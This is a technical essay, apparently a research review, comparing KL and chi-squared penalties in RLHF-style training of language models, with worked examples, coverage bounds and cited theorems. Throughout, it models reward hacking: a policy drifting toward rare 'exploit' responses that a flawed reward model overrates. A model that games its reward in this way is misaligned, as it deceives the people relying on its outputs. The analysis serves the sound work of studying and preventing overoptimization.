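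| Reference probability | KL (nats) | χ² | Ratio cap | β, KL penalty | β, (β/2) · χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 9 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 | 80 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.0 | 8,100 | 9,000 | 0.088 | 0.00011 |
| 1 in a million | 12.1 | 810,000 | 900,000 | 0.062 | 0.0000011 |

The same penalties appear outside language modelling. *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference* (Javeed, Kouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a statistical method that chooses a distribution over model parameters and penalises its divergence from a prior. In one example, the best predictions require concentrating all the probability on an ever smaller part of the parameter space. If that part has prior probability δ, the penalty is log(1/δ) in KL and 1/δ − 1 in χ².

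If the correct response has reference probability p, a hard cap of M on the density ratio limits its probability to M · p. With M = 10, a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴ can reach only 0.001, however good it is. Best-of-N is also limited to the responses it draws, so it needs about 23,000 draws for a 90% chance of including this one.

Under a support constraint, the policy can earn either all or none of the reward from a given response, depending on the threshold. If a correct response has a probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, a whole-response threshold of 10⁻⁵ lets the policy give it every time, while a threshold of 10⁻³ rules it out. BSPO's usual threshold of 10⁻⁴ applies to each token. A response is never more likely than its least likely token, so any response with a probability above 10⁻⁴ passes.

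KL has a similar limit at much lower probabilities or larger values of β. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning that earn a reward only at the end, proves that the KL-optimal policy cannot change the probability of any event by more than

(e^(R_max/β) − 1) · p,

where p is now the reference probability of earning any reward at all. At β = 0.5 and R_max = 1, a success rate of 10⁻⁴ can rise by at most 0.00064. A KL penalty therefore also leaves rare successes rare unless β is small. At β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the policy.

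### Comparing penalties fairly

The same β does not make the KL and chi-squared penalties equally strong, because β multiplies a different quantity in each. At β = 0.1, chi-squared looks far worse than KL at finding the rare correct response, but a developer who wanted the chi-squared policy to find it could set β to 0.0001. A better comparison would measure the true reward each penalty reaches at its own best β, and how far β can move from that best value before the result becomes poor.

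Answering both questions requires an example in which the reward model makes a mistake. We leave the first prompt unchanged and add a second, equally common one. On the second prompt, the reward model gives a score of 1 to a response, which we call the exploit, that has a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ and a true reward of −1. All other responses to this prompt have a score and a true reward of 0. The total true reward over the two prompts is then the probability of the success minus the probability of the exploit, so its maximum is 1.

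| | KL | (β/2) · χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Best β | 0.087 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of the success | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Probability of the exploit | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Total true reward | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| β that gives a total of at least 0.5 | 0.073 to 0.108 | 0.000002 to 0.0002 |

After tuning, the chi-squared constraint loses nothing on the rare success and still limits the exploit to 1%. KL does somewhat worse, and it works over a 1.5-fold range of β, compared with a 100-fold range for chi-squared.

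The two penalties are more alike here than their costs suggest. If the top response leads the others by a score of g and is rare, its new probability is approximately

- p/(p + p₀) under KL, with p₀ = e^(−g/β), and
- p/p₀ under chi-squared, up to a maximum of 1, with p₀ = β/g.

In both cases, p₀ is roughly how rare a response can be before the penalty holds it back. If developers choose the two values of β so that p₀ is the same, the KL probability is always between 50% and 100% of the chi-squared probability. Choosing β this way offsets the steep difference between log(1/p) and 1/p.

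p₀ is much more sensitive to changes in β or g under KL than under chi-squared. If the success leads by half a point instead of one and β stays at its tuned value, p₀ doubles under chi-squared and the success falls from a probability of 1 to 0.5. Under KL, p₀ rises from 0.00001 to 0.003 and the success falls from 0.91 to 0.03. If the reward model instead overrates the exploit by an extra point, so that it scores 2, the exploit's probability rises to 0.02 under chi-squared and to 0.9999 under KL. Real prompts differ in how widely their scores are spread, so using one β for all of them is a much worse compromise under KL. The two-prompt problem on which KL fails for every β relies on this sensitivity, because the safe response leads by very different amounts on the two prompts.

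The four-response example gives a similar result. At β = 0.1, KL earns 0.80 when the reward model is right, compared with 0.50 for the mixed penalty, but only 0.20 when the reward model is wrong. The β that does best when the reward model is wrong is 0.22 for KL and about 0.07 for the mixed penalty. At those values, KL earns 0.50 when the reward model is right and 0.42 when it is wrong, while the mixed penalty earns 0.52 and 0.48.

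Huang and colleagues acknowledge the worry that chi-squared might be too conservative, but reply that χPO's bias is no worse than DPO's. The tuned figures support this, though the claim would be false at β = 0.1. Their plot of the shortfall against the number of comparisons uses the best β for each method, so it is fair if methods should be judged after tuning.

Tuning the KL and chi-squared penalties separately can remove the difference between them. Javeed and colleagues balance each penalty against sampling error, which gives a weight of 1/(√n · log n) for KL and 1/n for chi-squared, where n is the number of observations. With these weights, their bounds on prediction error shrink at a rate of 1/√n for both penalties. Their problem has no counterpart to an exploit, so their results show only how much a penalty hurts performance, not how much protection it gives.

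In the language-model experiments, the stronger constraints mostly reduced reward too little to detect at the best settings. For example, χPO matched DPO on TL;DR at the standard β, although InferenceTimePessimism clearly trailed best-of-N on one model with a strong reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues allow a better comparison, because in four of their environments they also trained policies directly on the true reward. The best penalised policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from this training in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only about a fifth in the pandemic simulator, where it scored −10.24 against −2.65 for the policy trained on the true reward. Some of that gap must come from the proxy rather than the constraint, because the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns.

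### When the reference policy is weak

One objection to chi-squared limits is that they are useful only if the reference policy is already capable. If training can increase the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, a policy that almost never succeeds will still almost never succeed after training.

The problem is severe for long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds independently, and the policy earns a reward of 1 only if it gets every step right. The table shows the chance of success for the penalised optimum at β = 0.1.

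| Chance of getting each step right | Reference policy | With a KL penalty | With a (β/2) · χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 24% | 0.016% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 99% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 99.9% | 79% |
| 99% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary-looking improvement from 80% to 95% on each step makes each correct step only 1.2 times as likely, but it makes the complete sequence about 5,400 times as likely. A chi-squared penalty at this β would never allow that increase. A smaller β would allow it, but it would also allow the same increase for every equally rare, high-scoring exploit.

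However, nothing in the data distinguishes the two. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁴ under the reference policy has an 82% chance of never appearing in 1,000 comparisons drawn from that policy. A reward model that wrongly gives this response a full point but is right about everything else still has a mean squared error of only 10⁻⁴. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues call it hopeless to compete with the good response in their example.

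In their work on correlated proxies, Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation between proxy and true reward places no restriction on the true reward outside the reference policy's support, so the true reward can be arbitrarily bad there.

This reply seems right about what comparisons can establish, but developers may know more than the comparisons contain. With an answer key or a program's test suite, they can confirm a rare success the first time it appears. If the check is reliable, there is little reward error to guard against, and the constraint mostly just lowers the reward the policy can reach. Some methods that train on rule-based rewards drop even the KL penalty, which is consistent with this.

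A learned reward model may also generalise well enough to identify good unseen responses. How accurate it must be depends on the alternative. In the four-response example, always giving the safe response earns a reward of 0.5. Always giving the top-scoring unseen response earns 1 if the reward model is right about it and 0 if not, so it does better on average only if the reward model is right more than half the time. If mistakes were worse than a reward of 0, the reward model would have to be right more often. A developer can't learn this probability from the comparisons or from the choice of penalty, but setting a very small β in effect assumes that it is high.

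### Lowering the cost

The most direct remedy is a better reference policy. Under the chi-squared constraint, the correct response's optimal probability q is nearly proportional to its reference probability p until q reaches 1, so making the response ten times as likely under the reference policy makes it about ten times as likely after training. At β = 0.1, training raises a correct response from 1% to 11%, or from 10% to 100%. A better reference policy helps less under KL, which at the same β already raises a correct response from 1% to more than 99%.

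Developers can improve the reference policy by fine-tuning it on correct answers that people have written or checked. This raises p for responses that someone has judged good without raising it for exploits, so it adds information that the penalty lacks.

Resetting the reference policy to the latest trained policy adds no information by itself. With the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1, repeated resets would raise the correct response's probability from 0.01% to 0.11%, 1.2%, 13% and then 100% in four rounds. An equally rare exploit with the same score would become more likely at the same rate. Each round allows a density ratio of up to 11, so four rounds allow a ratio of more than 14,000, which removes the original protection.

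Resets work much better if developers collect fresh comparisons from each new policy. With 1,000 comparisons per round, the correct response appears on average 0.2 times in the first batch, 2.2 times in the second and 24 times in the third. Seeing it 24 times under the original reference policy would take about 120,000 comparisons. By the third batch, labellers have compared the response often enough to show whether its score is accurate, and an exploit would lose its high score before it became common.

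This procedure helps only if the reward model already gives the correct response a high score, since otherwise training does not make that response more common. It also takes time and money, and Huang and colleagues regard fresh feedback as impractical in many settings. When fresh feedback is available, there is less reason to use a strong penalty. A KL penalty at β = 0.1 would raise the correct response to 69% in a single round, so the next batch of feedback would be enough to settle whether it is correct. Until then, the policy would produce exploits just as often, which matters little if only labellers see them but a great deal if users do.

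A narrower penalty can also reduce the loss in reward. *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) trains diffusion language models and applies a chi-squared term only to tokens whose probability has risen unusually far, leaving ordinary changes to PPO and a KL penalty. The paper argues that penalising decreases as well would "unnecessarily resist useful exploration". The term is mainly meant to limit sudden jumps in the probability of tokens that were already likely, but a one-sided penalty also resists the large increase that a rare correct response needs.

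## What the guarantees assume about coverage

A chi-squared penalty strongly discourages a rare correct response, and the data also provide little information about that response. Most guarantees in this literature bound the learned policy's shortfall in terms of how well the data cover some set of policies. The theorems differ in which policies the data must cover, how coverage is defined, and whether they measure the shortfall in true reward or in reward minus the penalty.

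### One covered policy or all of them

The example with four responses shows the difference. The reference policy, which also produces the data, gives the safe response with probability 0.5, the good and bad responses with probability 0.005 each, and the filler response with probability 0.49.

| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Maximum ratio | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 1 | 0.255 |
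| Always safe | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Safe 95%, good 5% | 2.3 | 10 | 0.525 |
| Always good | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Always bad | 200 | 200 | 0 |

A single-policy guarantee depends only on the comparator's coefficient, which is 2 for always giving the safe response. An all-policy guarantee depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the learner might choose, which is 200. The number of comparisons needed for a given shortfall is proportional to the coefficient, so the all-policy guarantee requires a hundred times as many for the same shortfall against the safe response. An all-policy guarantee is not an argument for any particular penalty, because even a learner that maximises the fitted reward with no penalty has one, as Huang and colleagues point out.

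In the third row, moving 5% of the probability to the good response raises the coefficient, which is an average ratio, only from 2 to 2.3, but it raises the maximum ratio from 2 to 10. A bound that uses the average is therefore stronger. The χPO theorem uses the average, while several of the KL results below and the better of the two best-of-N bounds use the maximum.

When the data cover the best policy poorly, a single-policy guarantee ensures only that the learned policy does about as well as the best policy they cover well. Ignoring constants, and with β tuned to the comparator, the learned policy's reward is at least the comparator's reward minus √(C · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses. At ε = 0.1, this guarantees a reward of 0.36 with the safe response as comparator and nothing with the good one. At ε = 0.01, it guarantees 0.49 with the safe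 response and 0.86 with the good one. The good response gives the higher bound only when ε is below about 0.04. If no well-covered policy beats the reference policy, a learner can satisfy the guarantee without improving on the reference policy.

### Adding pessimism to a KL penalty

The lower bound for DPO applies to a KL penalty with no other protection against uncertain rewards. KL does much better if the learner first lowers the score of every response whose reward the data leave uncertain. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyse a method of this kind, KL-PCB, in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. Their learner sees noisy rewards for single responses, and they extend the results to comparisons between responses.

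1. Fit a reward model r̂ by least squares.
2. Subtract an allowance Γ(x,y), large enough that r̂ − Γ is very unlikely to exceed the true reward anywhere.
3. Return the KL-optimal policy for r̂ − Γ.

The allowance is proportional to D(x,y), whose square is the largest value, over all pairs of candidate reward functions g and h, of

(g(x,y) − h(x,y))² / E_ref[(g − h)²].

D² is large when two candidates can agree on typical reference responses and still disagree about y. In the four-response example, the two candidates differ by one point on the good and bad responses, which together make up 1% of reference responses. D² is therefore 100 for the good and bad responses and zero for the other two. Unlike a density ratio, D² accounts for generalisation, so a response that never appears in the data has a small D² if all the candidates that agree on common responses also agree on it.

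A simple version of pessimism solves the example. Suppose the data include neither rare response, and the learner scores every response at the lower of the two candidates' rewards for it. The safe response then scores 0.5 and the rest score 0. At β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy for these scores gives the safe response 99.3% of the time and earns 0.497. Plain KL earned 0.20 at the same β, and the mixed chi-squared penalty earned 0.478 at its best.

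This success reflects a general result. If r̂ is within Γ of the true reward everywhere, then for every comparator π_c,

true-reward shortfall ≤ β · KL(π_c ‖ π_ref) + 2 · E_c[Γ],

where E_c is the mean under the comparator. The learned policy maximises the pessimistic objective, so the comparator cannot score higher on it. That objective never overstates the learned policy's true reward, and it understates the comparator's by at most the two terms on the right. The bound involves uncertainty only about responses that the comparator gives, so it is a single-policy guarantee, in true reward, for a method with a KL penalty.

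The objection to KL is therefore to its use as a measure of uncertainty. Chi-squared is a better measure and needs only the two policies' probabilities, whereas computing Γ requires searching over reward functions for large disagreements. Zhao and colleagues say that heuristics can approximate D² for neural networks, but they tested their method on simulated bandit problems and handwritten digits, not on a language model. Huang and colleagues object that existing pessimistic methods either restrict the policy class or have no practical implementation faithful to the theory. The reward-model ensembles used as baselines for BSPO are a rough practical substitute, but they did not reliably prevent overoptimization.

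### Fast rates in the penalised objective

The main theorem of Zhao and colleagues concerns a different shortfall. They score a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, and compare it with π*, the KL-optimal policy for the true reward. To bring this penalised shortfall down to a small value Δ, KL-PCB needs about

n ≈ D²_* · log N / (β · Δ)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Here D²_* is the mean of D² under π*, and N is the number of candidate reward functions. Halving the shortfall takes twice as many samples, whereas a 1/√n rate would require four times as many.

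The faster rate comes from the curvature of the objective. Near the maximum, a small error in the policy lowers the objective by roughly the square of that error. The shortfall is at most 1/β times the mean *squared* error of the score used for training. This mean is taken under the KL-optimal policy for some weighted average of the true reward and the score, and the data may cover that policy badly. Pessimism removes this problem. If the score is never above the true reward, shifting weight from the true reward to the score moves probability away from the responses that the score underrates most. The mean squared error is then largest under π*, so the data need to cover only π*.

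They also prove that coverage must multiply the sample size. For β below about 0.36 and any C* between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), there is a problem where π* has a maximum ratio of at most C*, yet every method needs on the order of

C* · log N · min(1/(β · Δ), 1/Δ²)

samples. The upper bound uses D² and the lower bound uses the maximum ratio, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two do not quite match.

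Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close this gap for problems with S prompts and A possible responses, where the reward of one response carries no information about another. With C as the maximum ratio of π*, the best achievable shortfall is of order S·A·C/(βn) if β is above √(S·A·C/n), and √(S·A·C/n) if β is below it. The fast rate therefore disappears when the penalty is weak. (For a language model, A is the number of possible texts, so these formulas show how the error scales but give no usable sample size.)

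### Why plain DPO can still fail

The KL-PCB theorem does not apply to DPO because DPO has no allowance Γ. The comparator also differs. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, π* gives the good response 60% of the time, with a density ratio of about 119. A hundred comparisons therefore barely cover the "single policy" that the data must cover.

The choice of objective matters even more. Because a penalty is never negative, a policy's true reward is at least its penalised reward. It follows that, against any comparator,

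true-reward shortfall ≤ penalised shortfall + the comparator's own penalty.

With a fixed β, the comparator's penalty stays the same however much data one collects. Shrinking β reduces this penalty but raises the other term, which is proportional to 1/(βn). Even if D²_* did not change with β, the best choice of β would give a bound that falls only as 1/√n.

Ji and colleagues also list an earlier result for learning from preferences without pessimism, with a penalised shortfall of order e^(1/β) · log N/(βn). This result is compatible with both halves of the lower bound for DPO, although it looks like a fast rate for ordinary KL training. When β is at most 1/(2 log n), e^(1/β) is at least n², so the bound exceeds any possible reward and gives no guarantee. When β is larger, DPO falls short because the penalty keeps it too close to the reference policy. The penalised shortfall does not include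 this loss, because the penalty also keeps π* close to the reference policy.

### Chi-squared without a coverage condition

Zhao and colleagues prove a fast rate with no coverage condition and no pessimism for some f-divergence penalties, including chi-squared. An f-divergence is a mean of the form E_ref[f(w)], where f is a convex function of the density ratio w. The result requires f to be strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative never falls below some positive number. Chi-squared meets this requirement because the second derivative of (w − 1)² is 2. KL does not, because the second derivative of w · log w is 1/w, which approaches zero as w grows.

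With a penalty of (β/2) · χ², the penalised shortfall is at most about ε²/β. In the four-response example with the wrong reward function, ε² is 0.01, so at β = 0.1 the limit is 0.1, and the actual penalised shortfall is 0.035. With a plain KL penalty at the same β, the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective is 0.60.

Coverage returns when one asks about true reward, because the comparator's own penalty is (β/2) · (C − 1). The bound on the true-reward shortfall is then

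(β/2) · (C − 1) + ε²/β,

which has the same shape as the χPO theorem. A very heavy penalty makes the distinction obvious. At β = 10 the reference policy is within 0.003 of the best possible penalised reward, yet it earns 0.245 less than always giving the safe response. One can learn the penalised optimum without good coverage partly because a strong penalty leaves so little to learn.

The simulations agree with the theory. In a simulated bandit problem, changing the reference policy had a lasting effect on the penalised shortfall under KL, while the chi-squared curves for the different policies nearly coincided once samples were plentiful. On the handwritten digits, the difference faded under both penalties, but more slowly under KL.

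*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends the pessimistic approach to the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy instead of the new one. The rate in the penalised objective is again 1/n, but in the case without generalisation, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the maximum density ratio, which can be enormous. Forward KL mainly discourages the policy from dropping responses, so it does little to stop a rare response from becoming common. The optimal policy has density ratio β/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If a one-in-a-million response scores one point higher than every other response, this policy gives it 90% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 2% under the usual KL penalty.

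### Coverage within a KL ball

Some theorems for KL methods assume local coverage, which falls between covering one policy and covering all of them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this as every policy with a KL divergence of at most τ from the reference having a maximum ratio of at most C_τ. If the learned policy stays within that KL limit, its penalised reward is at most C_τ · ε below that of the best policy within the limit, where ε² is the mean squared error in reward differences between reference responses.

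Chen and colleagues' basic algorithm rejects any update that would take the policy outside the KL ball. Checking this requires responses sampled from the updated policy but no new human labels, because the KL divergence depends only on the two models' probabilities. The practical version instead takes smaller steps when a length-adjusted estimate of the divergence grows too large, and they say the theorem does not cover this version.

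A KL ball does not imply local coverage. Raising a one-in-a-million response to a probability of 1 in 1,000 creates a ratio of 1,000 at a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. Raising it to 1 in 100 creates a ratio of 10,000 at 0.08 nats. With a budget of τ, a policy can raise a response of reference probability p to about τ/log(1/p), which is a ratio of roughly

τ / (p · log(1/p)).

If a text has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference policy, a KL divergence of one nat is enough for the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's to reach about 4 × 10⁹⁷. The KL divergence is also averaged over prompts, while local coverage limits the ratio on every prompt, so a policy may use its whole KL budget on one rare prompt.

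Chen and colleagues state that coverage is a separate assumption. If it must hold for every conceivable policy in the ball, it is almost as demanding as all-policy coverage. It would be more plausible if it had to hold only for policies that training could reach, since a network may be unable to make one strange text more likely without changing the probabilities of many others. But then the size of C_τ depends on how the network generalises, which the KL divergence does not measure.

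### Fresh comparisons

Collecting labels for the current policy's own responses changes the requirement. Kim and colleagues analyse DPO when it draws each new batch of comparisons from the latest policy. If every batch is larger than a threshold set by coverage, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The total number of comparisons needed for an error of δ is then on the order of

C · log(1/δ), compared with C/δ² for learners that sample only from the starting policy,

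where C is their feature-based coverage measure. With C = 100 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is about 460 comparisons instead of a million.

The first batch locates the target policy roughly. Every policy in that neighbourhood covers the target better than the starting policy did, so the second batch is more informative, and so on. Only the first batch therefore has to be large enough to make up for the starting policy's coverage. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that in the worst case any learner, online or offline, needs about that many samples before it can find a good policy.

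They also propose choosing in advance which responses to compare, so that the pairs are informative about every feature. This removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage and needs only two rounds. Both results assume that the target policy's log probabilities are linear in known features, and measure success by closeness to the KL-optimal policy.

Fresh data also reduce the importance of the penalty's shape. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study a learner that adds a bonus to uncertain responses, the opposite of what KL-PCB does. Over T rounds its total penalised shortfall grows only as log T, for a family of penalties that includes KL and the mixture of chi-squared with KL. (Pure chi-squared falls outside the theorem because it can set probabilities to exactly zero.)

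The argument for optimism mirrors the one for pessimism. If the score is never below the true reward, the bound depends on the squared error under the learned policy, which also generates the next comparisons. The policy produces an overrated response more often, so labellers see it and its score falls. This optimism would be dangerous offline, where nobody would label the overrated response. The penalty affects the bound through a constant, which is 1 for KL, less than 1 for the mixture, and the largest density ratio for forward KL.

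### When the data or the reward class do not fit

Zhao and colleagues and Ji and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the reference policy produced the data. If another model did, the coefficient that matters compares the learned policy with that model, as Kim and colleagues note for their lower bound. The penalty still compares it with the reference policy. Suppose no response is more than K times as likely under the reference policy as under the data policy. Then

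coverage coefficient relative to the data ≤ K · coverage coefficient relative to the reference policy.

If K is 1,000, a penalty that holds the second coefficient at 10 ensures only that the first coefficient is at most 10,000. The reference policy's own coefficient may be as high as 1,000, so even the modest guarantee that training will not do much worse than the reference policy is weak. One remedy is to penalise departures from a model of the data, as BSPO does.

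Nearly all of these theorems also assume that the true reward is among the candidates. When it isn't, the transfer bound √(C · ε²) levels off however much data one collects. For example, if the root-mean-square error ε never falls below 0.01, the bound for a policy with a coefficient C of 100 stays at or above 0.1.

Explicit pessimism also gives no protection where the candidates agree but are all wrong, because the allowance Γ depends on their disagreement and is zero there. In the four-response example, both candidates give the safe response 0.5. If its true reward were 0, KL-PCB would still apply no pessimism to it. A density-ratio penalty doesn't depend on the candidates, so it would still limit how far the policy could move towards that response. This is a reason to keep some penalty on the ratio even when a good uncertainty estimate is available.

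### Preferences that no reward explains

The Bradley-Terry model rules out cyclic preferences. When there is no single reward to maximise, one can look for the minimax winner, the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent. In a perfect cycle of three responses, this policy gives each response a third of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find a minimax winner. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences. In both, some minimax winner has a maximum ratio of at most 2, and the learner knows that one of two preference models is correct. Yet for any number of comparisons and any algorithm, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two problems. The duality gap is twice the best rival's margin over the learned policy, where a margin is twice the win rate minus one. A gap of 1/8 therefore means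 that some rival beats the learned policy about 53% of the time.

Suppose the data contain only responses A and B, equally often, and people are indifferent between the two. A third response, C, never appears. In one world, C always beats B but loses to A 75% of the time, so A is a minimax winner. In the other world, A and B swap roles. The data look the same in both worlds, so more comparisons cannot help a learner tell them apart. The best a learner can do is give each response a third of the time, and in either world some rival beats that policy 58% of the time. This could not happen under Bradley-Terry, because if people were indifferent between A and B, both would be equally likely to beat C.

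To recognise a winner, a learner has to know how that winner fares against its rivals, including those the data don't cover. Huang and colleagues give a positive result under a stronger condition. Their iterative version of χPO fits a model of preferences, then repeatedly trains the policy against its own earlier versions, using the mixed penalty. The method finds an approximate minimax winner if, for any policy, some well-covered rival does nearly as well against it as the best rival does. This condition fails in the example above because C has no covered substitute.

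### Long responses

Coverage coefficients computed from density ratios grow exponentially with length. If a policy changes each token's distribution independently, the mean ratio of the whole response is the product of the tokens' mean ratios. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.05 per token and 200 tokens,

1 + χ² = 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000.

The KL divergence only adds up. It is at most log(1.05) per token, so it cannot exceed 9.8 nats for the whole response.

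For example, suppose the reference policy chooses between two equally likely words at each of 200 positions, and the new policy makes the small change of choosing the first one 61% of the time. The chi-squared divergence is then 0.05 per token and the total KL divergence is about 5 nats. Under the single-policy bound, matching this policy could take 17,000 times as many comparisons as matching the reference policy. At 400 tokens the factor is about 300 million. To keep the coefficient at 11 over 200 tokens, the new policy could choose the first word at most about 55.5% of the time.

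Such a bound allows the reward to depend arbitrarily on the exact sequence of words. Suppose instead that the reward rises with the number of times the first word appears, and the reward model has the slope slightly wrong. The mean squared error on pairs of one new and one reference response is then only about six times the error on pairs of two reference responses. That factor grows in proportion to length, not exponentially.

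The smaller factor applies only when we know that the reward has this simple form. D² and the feature-based coverage of Kim and colleagues both use this knowledge, which makes them far less demanding than density ratios for long responses. They also assume that the candidate reward functions correctly relate one response's reward to another's, which is the assumption that fails when a reward model extrapolates badly.
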